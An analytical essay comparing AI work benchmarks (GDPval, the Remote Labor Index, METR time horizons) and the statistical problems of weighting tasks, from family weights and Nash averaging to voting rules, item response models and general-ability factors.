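It is less clear that length alone explains the gap. GPT-5's result is roughly what we would expect if success rates multiplied, since a system that succeeds at 39% of seven-hour tasks would then complete about 2% of projects four times as long. Models also did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on a later round of the Remote Labor Index, says that projects in the index that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI. The match between GPT-5's result and the 2% estimate is therefore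 probably a coincidence.

The instructions don't explain much of the gap either. Neither test requires the AI to find out what the client wants, which is a difficult part of many jobs. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each Remote Labor Index brief and its files contained everything needed to complete the project. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Including this work in every task would probably lower scores on both tests.

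The kinds of work included probably matter more. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Manus passed about six of the 240 projects (2.5%). If the index had included another 40 writing projects and Manus had passed 36 of them, its score would have been about 15% (42 of 280). Leaving out tutoring, customer service and project management, which require contact with other people, may have raised the scores.

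Hong and colleagues similarly dropped a simple chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but it makes the total score a poor estimate of how much work AI can do.

A low score can reflect trouble with files as well as poor professional judgement. About 18% of the AI deliverables in the Remote Labor Index had corrupt, empty or unusable files. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by prompting it to check its work thoroughly, including by viewing its files as images.

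### One professional is not a percentile

GDPval's 47.6% and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% come from comparing a system with one person's work on each task, so they are not percentiles. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare the system with a large sample of people who all did the same tasks. If the people whose work was used in the benchmarks were a random sample of their professions, the average win rate, with ties counted as half, would estimate the system's average percentile. But OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write GDPval's tasks, so Claude Opus 4.1 would probably have beaten ordinary practitioners more often.

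An average win rate also can't show how many tasks a system does better than most professionals. A system at the 48th percentile on every task would win about 48% of comparisons but would be below the median on every task. Another system could get the same score by beating every expert on 48% of the tasks and losing to all of them on the rest.

Disagreement between judges may have widened the gap between the two benchmarks. If each GDPval grader had picked the worse product 18% of the time, at random, two graders would have agreed about 71% of the time, as they did. A system whose work was always worse would then still have won 18% of its comparisons. The real effect on weak models must be smaller, because graders agreed more about them and GPT-4o won only 12.5%. On the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues used majority votes and rechecked every AI deliverable that passed, so few of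 the passes are likely to be mistakes.

The Remote Labor Index's standard is, if anything, more lenient than GDPval's, so a stricter pass mark doesn't explain its low scores. Work slightly worse than the professional's can pass on the Remote Labor Index if a client would still accept it, but would lose the comparison on GDPval.

GPT-5's GDPval score would rise from 39% to about 82% if every acceptable output counted as a pass. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the outputs that had lost to the professional's. The experts rated about 29% of these as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the human version. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker.

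### Scores in 2026

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Best system | Projects passed |
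|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise up to July came from giving agents more resources. In the original test, generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. 新智元 reports that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and that all agents had up to 24 hours. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. These changes make the scores a better guide to what AI can do with a generous budget, but they also make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

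The July score also covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still far above the original best.

A current figure for GDPval is harder to give. The 47.6% from 2025 is too old to represent today's models, and EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval score for its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

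Even so, the relative gap between the best scores has narrowed. In autumn 2025, the best GDPval score was 19 times the best Remote Labor Index score. It can now be at most 2.4 times as high, because no score can exceed 100%. The gap in percentage points has also narrowed, unless the best GDPval score is now above 86.4%.

A score of 41.3% on freelance projects doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of other jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

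### Most tasks or most value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This could mean more than half of all the tasks that people are paid to do, or tasks that account for more than half of the value, and a system could meet one of these standards but not the other.

Seven of GDPval's 44 occupations account for about 53% of the total pay: general managers, registered nurses, software developers, financial managers, lawyers, accountants and customer service representatives. A system that outperformed people in only these seven would cover more of the pay than one that outperformed people in only the other 37 (about 53% against 47%), but far fewer of the occupations (16% against 84%).

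GDPval uses money to choose its occupations but then weights them equally in the score. Real estate, government and information supply 15 of the 44 occupations, and therefore about 34% of the score, but only 7% of the pay. A system that won or tied on 70% of the tasks in those three sectors and 36% of the others would score 47.6% on GDPval, but 38% if the occupations were weighted by pay. A system that won or tied on 20% and 62% respectively would have almost the same GDPval score, but 59% when weighted by pay.

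Weighting by pay can overstate a system's competence, because total pay includes work that GDPval doesn't test. Registered nurses together earn $323 billion a year, more than a tenth of the total, and much of that is for physical care. A system that wrote excellent nursing reports would get credit for the full $323 billion.

The charter also requires a system to outperform people, but GDPval's 47.6% includes ties. The phrase "highly autonomous" suggests that the system should work out much of the brief itself, which neither benchmark requires.

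### Projects passed and dollars earned

The Remote Labor Index reports the share of projects an agent passes and the total price of those projects, which it calls dollars earned. The full set is worth $143,991.

| Agent, 2025 | Projects passed | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
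| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent's share of the total project value was less than half its pass rate, because the agents mostly succeeded at lower-value projects. The six or so projects that Manus passed were worth about $290 each, compared with an average of $633 for the whole set. GPT-5 passed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, although with so few successes, one extra project could have reversed their order.

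Expensive projects also make a money-weighted score unstable. The largest project cost $22,500, or nearly 16% of the total value. An agent that completed only that project would pass 0.4% of projects but earn 13 times as much as Manus did.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, an earlier 2025 benchmark, also scored models by their earnings, using freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. A job's price didn't correlate with a model's chance of success, so scoring by jobs completed or by money earned should give similar results. Price therefore doesn't always indicate how hard a job is for AI.

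Dollars earned can also exceed what an employer would save, because someone has to check the work. On GDPval, an average task cost $361 for a professional to do and $86 for a professional to review. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost if an expert tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the task if the result wasn't good enough. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, but the estimated cost fell by only about 15%. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the cost rose.

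### Why prices make unstable weights

Prices depend on both the work and who does it. Dividing average price by average time gives about $42 an hour for the GDPval tasks and $22 for the Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval values a task by multiplying its hours by the median US wage for the occupation, while the Remote Labor Index mostly uses what freelancers reported earning. An hour of similar work could therefore get very different weights in the two tests.

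A task's price can also fall because AI can now do it. Suppose a market consists of ten logos at $200 each and one building design at $2,000, and an AI system can make only the logos. It can do 50% of the work by value. If competition then cuts the price of a logo to $5, the logos are worth $50 out of $2,050, and the system's share falls to 2.4% even though its abilities haven't changed.

If work is valued at current prices, AI could keep taking over new kinds of work without ever doing "most economically valuable work", because each kind would lose value once AI could do it. But if clients responded to the lower price by ordering 400 logos, the system's share would return to 50%.

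Keeping the original prices avoids this problem. Mazeika and colleagues do this with autoflation, the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing a fixed set of projects. For each project, they use the professional's price or the cost of a successful AI attempt, whichever is lower. If each AI logo in the example costs $5 to make, the cost of the whole set falls from $4,000 to $2,050, so autoflation is 49%.

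Fixed prices allow systems to be compared over time, but they gradually become outdated. Most of the Remote Labor Index projects with known dates were less than five years old, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust their prices for inflation. A company deciding what to automate this year would need current prices, but the original prices are better for tracking progress since 2025.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) instead chooses work by how much money AI is likely to earn from it. The paper argues that AI revenue will be concentrated in a few fields, so a benchmark for frontier models should not follow shares of GDP. Its benchmark includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. This selection suits an investor, but it depends on a forecast of where AI will be useful, which is partly what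 a benchmark is meant to show.

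## METR's time horizon: task length and task families

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, reports how long a task an AI system can do, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report what share of a set of tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the time the AI spends. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is about 2 hours 17 minutes.

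### From task lengths to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

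Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if *β* is 1, but only about 38 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

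A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of about two hours therefore depends on which two-hour tasks METR included.

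METR also says that a task should be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault is a single long task. Without this rule, bundling could inflate the horizon. If a system succeeds at 95% of unrelated one-hour jobs, it completes a bundle of ten about 60% of the time, and an analyst who called the bundle one task could report a horizon of more than ten hours.

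### The latest figures

Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks, which range in length from about a second to about 30 hours. In March 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and advises against taking the exact number literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and their lengths are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

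METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new round adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is well beyond the longest task in version 1.1, so the week-long figure depends heavily on the new tasks and on how well METR estimated their lengths.

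### Weighting by family

Many of the 228 tasks resemble one another. METR sorts them into 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family has a weight of 4. This is a compromise between counting every task equally, which would give the family a weight of 16, and counting every family equally, which would give it 1.

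The square root reduces the influence of large families, but someone still has to decide which tasks belong together. The same 16 tasks can have very different total weights:

| Label given to the 16 tasks | Every task equal | Square-root rule | Every family equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family of 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Four families of 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Sixteen families of 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Under METR's rule, *n* tasks divided into *k* equal families have a total weight of √(*kn*). Suppose a system passes 16 tasks and fails eight others that are each in their own family. Its weighted pass rate is 33% if the 16 tasks form one family, 50% if they form four equal families, and 67% if each is its own family.

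The best discount depends on how similar the results within a family are. If results on *n* tasks have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) unrelated tasks. METR's square-root rule counts 16 tasks as 4, which matches this formula when *r* is 0.2, but it counts 4 tasks as 2, which matches only when *r* is 0.33. The rule therefore suits a suite in which results are less correlated within large families than within small ones. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model instead uses the results to estimate how much difficulty the tasks in a family share, although it still uses METR's family labels.

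METR found that removing the weighting changed the horizons on its actual suite by less than 10%. The weights only set how much each task affects the fitted curve, so they hardly matter if a system does about as well in large families as in small ones at the same task length. The example above assumes that performance differs between large and small families.

### Changing the suite and the statistics

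The choice of tasks matters much more. To calculate its confidence intervals, METR repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The resulting horizons often vary by a factor of two in either direction. METR's tests in March 2026 also measured the effect of several other choices on recent systems:

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
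|---|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Use only the private tasks | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | larger changes, mostly lower |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | smaller effect |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower (range 0–60%) | perhaps 20% higher (range 0–50%) |
| Drop the family weighting | less than 10% | less than 10% |
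| Drop the set of very short tasks | less than 10% | less than 10% |

A few tasks can substantially change a system's measured time horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, so a system might have seen them in training. Excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A suite without RE-Bench would have been just as defensible, but it would have made Opus 4.6 look much less capable.

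Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a system's 50% horizon can fall when the system improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The standard curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them. When METR changed the data so that the system succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Someone choosing an assistant for routine work would prefer the altered system, but a ranking by 50% horizon would put it lower.

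Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which raises the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The ranges in the table are wide because this extrapolation goes beyond the data.

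In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the 50% horizons by 28–47%, because a task that defeats some people is probably longer than the successful times suggest. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every task length by the same number scales all the horizons equally, so their growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if, for example, METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

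Even if task times were measured perfectly, a tenfold increase in length might not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases look the same size on METR's chart. A curve that allows difficulty to stay nearly flat in this range predicted AI success better than METR's curve under all three ways of weighting tasks and families.

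### Software and other kinds of work

Drawing new samples from a task suite cannot show how a system would do on work the suite leaves out. METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people nevertheless share METR's time-horizon chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against this reading and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

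METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons across domains using nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. In visual computer use, where a system works with a screen, mouse and keyboard, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be part of the reason. The creators of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, had traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks.

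A single horizon for both kinds of work would depend heavily on the share of tasks of each kind. Suppose a system has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, with *β* equal to 1 in both. The table gives the task length at which the system would succeed at half of all tasks, for different mixes of the two.

| Software tasks | Computer-use tasks | Combined 50% horizon |
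|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 minutes |
| 75% | 25% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 50% | 14 minutes |
| 25% | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 0% | 100% | 2 minutes |

The best reply to the objection is that horizons may grow at the same rate across domains even if their lengths differ. METR found that horizons for computer use were about two years behind those for software but growing about as fast. If both horizons in the example doubled every four months, the horizon in every row of the table would too, and the choice of mix would not affect the trend.

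This reply works only where growth rates are similar. METR estimated that the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. If half of a mix doubled every 4 months and the other half every 20, the combined horizon would double every 6.7 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, which makes systems easier to train. Most of METR's nine benchmarks also have answers that software can check. For several of them, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed the curve was as steep as in its software suite.

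Computer use has improved since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but this score doesn't measure time horizon, so it can't show whether the horizon gap between computer use and software tasks has narrowed.

Data from inside AI companies cast more doubt on the common trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that METR-style 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a different capability index. Employees may also give AI tasks that are unclear or impossible, while METR designs its tasks to be well specified.

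### Where length predicts little

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI, and in some kinds of work they are barely harder. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR reasonably left such benchmarks out of its main comparison, which therefore covers only domains where a time horizon makes sense.

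Task length may affect AI success less in ordinary office work than in METR's tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that are at least partly text-based. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points, and in 11 of the 22 job families the effect of length was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mertens and colleagues estimate that success falls about four times as steeply in METR's data. They doubt that errors in measuring length explain the difference, and think it more likely that the cause is office tasks being open-ended while METR's are more clear-cut.

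Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the pass mark moves the horizon a lot. Workers judged 60% of the responses at least minimally sufficient, 50% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The fitted 50% horizons for these standards are roughly 100 hours, two to three hours, and a fraction of a second, respectively. If success fell with task length as steeply as in METR's data, moving from the first standard to the second would shorten the horizon by a factor of only about 2.4. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to track success rates at fixed task lengths, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

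### What a horizon adds to a count

Where length does predict difficulty, a time horizon helps show whether a system can complete a long chain of dependent steps. A count of completed tasks misses this because it gives one point for looking up a fact and one point for ten hours of debugging, whereas METR's curve treats the debugging as a much longer task.

But the length of a task also depends on the person doing it. The professionals METR times have little background on each task, like a new employee or a freelancer. If METR instead timed staff who already knew the project, and they needed half as long, every task length and every time horizon would halve with no change in the AI. An "eight-hour task" in the suite may take only a morning for the person whose job a manager hopes to automate.

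Task length also doesn't measure how hard it is to tell good work from bad. Newsroom America reports that, for its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, although newer systems came closer than those from a year earlier. METR had already found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

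A time horizon also doesn't reflect how much work of each length there is. Suppose a clerk spends 33 hours a month on two-minute entries and 10 hours on one audit. Raising a system's horizon from 2 hours to 20 would be a large rise on METR's chart. Most of the benefit to the clerk would be in the audit, which takes less than a quarter of their time, and a colleague who only makes entries would see almost no benefit.

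## Attempts at a score that does not depend on how tasks are counted

Adding copies of a task to a test can reverse the ranking of two systems even though neither system has changed. Suppose system A scores 80 on one task and 40 on another, while system B scores 50 and 60. A has the higher average, 60 to 55. If the tester adds two copies of the second task, B leads 57.5 to 50.

METR's family weights reduce this effect, but someone must first decide which tasks are related. Other researchers have sought rules for detecting repetition from the scores.

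### Weights from a game between systems and tasks

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging, which takes the weights from the solution of a game. One player chooses systems and wants a high score, while the other chooses tasks and wants a low one. Each player may mix several options. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their own mixture, and the second player's mixture gives the task weights. (The generalized means applied to the AGI score, by contrast, keep equal weights and change how far strengths offset weaknesses.)

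If the first task in the example has weight *w*, A scores 40 + 40*w* and B scores 60 − 10*w*. The second player chooses *w* to make the higher score as low as possible, which happens when the scores are equal, at *w* = 0.4. The second task then has weight 0.6, and both systems score 56. When the tester adds the two copies, the three identical tasks share the 0.6, and both systems still score 56.

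A and B tie because all the systems in the first player's mixture must score the same; otherwise the player would drop the weaker ones. This tie doesn't mean that A and B are equally good. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, most of them AI programs, on 54 Atari video games and found that a human tied with the best programs. They suggest that the collection has too many games that suit programs and too few that test specifically human skills. The human's tie is evidence that people still had strengths the programs lacked, but not that people and programs played the 54 games equally well.

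Balduzzi and colleagues present indifference to copies as a general property of the method, but it can fail when several sets of weights solve the game. Suppose a system C scores 57 on both tasks. The first player now does best by choosing C, and the second can put anything from 30% to 42.5% of the weight on the first task without letting A or B score above 57. Nash averaging then picks the most even weights. These put 42.5% on the first task when there are only two tasks, so A beats B by 57 to 55.75, but 30% when the two extra copies are included, so B beats A by 57 to 52.

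Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced deviation ratings, which avoid this problem. A system's rating is what a player would gain on average by switching to it from the equilibrium, so the best systems get zero and the others get negative ratings. The method chooses the equilibrium that makes the largest gain as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In the example with three systems, C gets 0, and A and B both get −1, with or without the copies.

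Deviation ratings also work for games with more than two players. Marris and colleagues used a three-player game to rate models on LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks. Two players each choose a model and win or lose by the difference between their models' scores. The third chooses the task and earns the size of that difference, whoever wins, and so prefers tasks that separate the models. On results from August 2024, four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was good at a different task, such as summarizing for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A buyer who only needed summaries would learn more from the summarizing score than from the rating.

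A score that ignores copies can still change when someone divides the work more finely, because the parts of a task are rarely copies of each other. Suppose the second task in the opening example has two equal halves. A scores 40 on each, while B scores 20 on one and 100 on the other, so their scores on the whole task are still 40 and 60. If the tester lists the halves separately, the second player can put all the weight on the half that B does badly. A and B have equal deviation ratings before the split, but A leads by 20 points after it. An average weighted by hours would be the same before and after the split.

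### When a few tasks decide the result

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, object that Nash averaging can ignore most of the results. When they compared eight programs that play Atari games, it gave weight to only four of the 54 games. After they added a human and a program that plays at random, it again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents, Nash averaging used two of the eight tasks. It put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

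Nash averaging also needs scores on a common scale. With raw Atari scores, it would put all the weight on Skiing because every program scores below −10,000 in that game.

Lanctot and colleagues also object that a rule that ignores copies gives the user no way to make an important task count more. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "removes control from the user". This lack of control can be an advantage on a public leaderboard. Marris and colleagues point out that anyone can submit prompts to Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, and could raise a model's rating by sending many similar prompts that suit it. But an employer whose staff spend 60% of their time on client work has a good reason to give client work 60% of the weight.

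Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. The user can give some tasks more votes than others, and the scores need no common scale because only their order matters. The voting rule they favour, maximal lotteries, compares the systems in pairs and counts how many more tasks one wins than the other. A system that beats every rival on a majority of tasks comes first. If the majorities form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule gives several systems a probability of being chosen. All nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried on the eight Atari programs put the same program first.

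Voting discards the size of each difference. If B beats A by one point on two tasks and loses by 50 on a third, B wins the vote 2–1. Voting is also sensitive to copied tasks. In the opening example, the vote is 1–1 with two tasks and 3–1 for B after the copying. Some voting rules ignore copies of systems but not copies of tasks. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because a rule that ignored copied tasks would prevent users from choosing the task weights.

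A score's sensitivity to copies may matter little if nobody has padded the test with them. Elo, the chess rating system, estimates ratings from wins and losses, and copies can distort those ratings. Yet *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) found Elo consistently reliable at approaching the correct ranking from limited data. A newer voting-based method did about as well on simulated data and significantly better on Atari results.

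### Sharing weight among similar tasks

Another approach is to let similar tasks share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, do this using the distance between tasks. In the opening example, the copies are at distance zero from the second task, so the three tasks share the half of the weight that the second task had before it was copied. A keeps its lead of 60 to 55. Unlike family labels, distances can also show that two tasks are similar but not identical.

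However, no such rule can have every desirable property. Suppose three of four tasks are very similar and the fourth is unrelated, so the three share half of the weight. If two of the three are much closer still to each other, they can be treated almost as one task, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. If all three are equally close, each gets 1/6. The difference between the two arrangements can be arbitrarily small, yet the third task's weight is 50% larger in the first.

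Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore settle for weaker requirements. Nearly identical tasks must get nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy must leave the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged. The user still has to supply the distances between tasks. Two letters might be close in subject but far apart in difficulty, and the user has to decide which matters.

### Estimating ability from patterns of success

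Item response models, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimate a hidden ability instead of adding up scores. In a common version, the chance that a system passes a task is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the task separates slightly weaker systems from slightly stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of passing. A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if *a* is 1 and 88% of the time if *a* is 2. Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

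Padding a test with very easy tasks raises the percentage passed but barely changes the estimated ability, because the statistical model gives a capable system a high probability of passing them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates for language models that a task is most informative when its difficulty is close to the system's ability. Among tasks with the same discrimination, one that a system has an even chance of passing gives about five times as much information as one it has a 95% chance of passing.

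Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. Under the model's assumptions, once a system's ability is known, its success on one task gives no information about its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this can be false even for a language model that remembers nothing between questions, because two questions may both depend on a factor other than ability.

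Suppose a system passes six of ten tasks that all have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Its estimated ability is ln(6/4), or 0.41, with a standard error of 0.65. The tester then adds ten copies of a task the system passed. The system passes all the copies, so it has now passed 16 of 20 tasks, and its estimated ability rises to ln(16/4), or 1.39. The standard error falls to 0.56, which makes the estimate look more precise even though the copies added no information.

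Real benchmarks also violate this assumption. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks. Some pairs of questions remained linked even after they accounted for a general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. They then ranked the models by general ability, correcting for factors such as model size, type of training and who had submitted the model. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%. The change reflects all the corrections together, so it doesn't show how much near-duplicates matter on their own.

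Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured the repetition in the same leaderboard. Their measure uses the share of the variation between models that lies along each independent direction:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

The result ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one direction, to 6, when it is spread equally over six. The leaderboard's six scores gave 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard's average counted nearly the same information twice. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time.

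The number of categories in a benchmark was a poor guide to its breadth. MMLU-Pro's 14 academic subjects had an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. BigCodeBench, which has the single label "practical coding", had about eight or nine dimensions distinguishable from chance.

The measured amount of repetition also depends on how finely researchers divide the results. On a benchmark that tests whether models can use software functions, Sha and Zhao found that the second direction explained 26% of the variation in scores for whole categories, but only 5% of the variation in scores for single questions.

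Two tasks that test the same ability may still be separate pieces of work. If every model that translates contracts well also translates manuals well, a tester can drop one of the two tasks and still rank the models. But a translation agency that sells both services has to count both when it estimates how much work AI could do.

### One general ability or several

If a single general ability determined all scores, the choice of tasks would hardly affect how systems rank. Studies of AI benchmarks often find one dominant factor, a hidden variable that accounts for much of the variation between models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores on ten benchmarks across 156 models.

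Part of this factor may reflect progress over time, because newer models tend to do better at everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including GDPval. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and 59.6% after adjusting for release date. This drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. The adjustment also removes real improvement, since newer models are better partly because developers have learned how to build them.

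Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu's own rule kept only one, but three factors predicted scores on four work-related benchmarks slightly better than a simple average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. A single score therefore leaves out a little useful information, at least under the linear methods that fitted the data best.

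A factor can stay stable when the tests change. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in 83 models and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across six domains and 81.4% across five. But the tests in every domain were meant to measure creativity, so dropping a domain is a milder change than adding a new kind of work.

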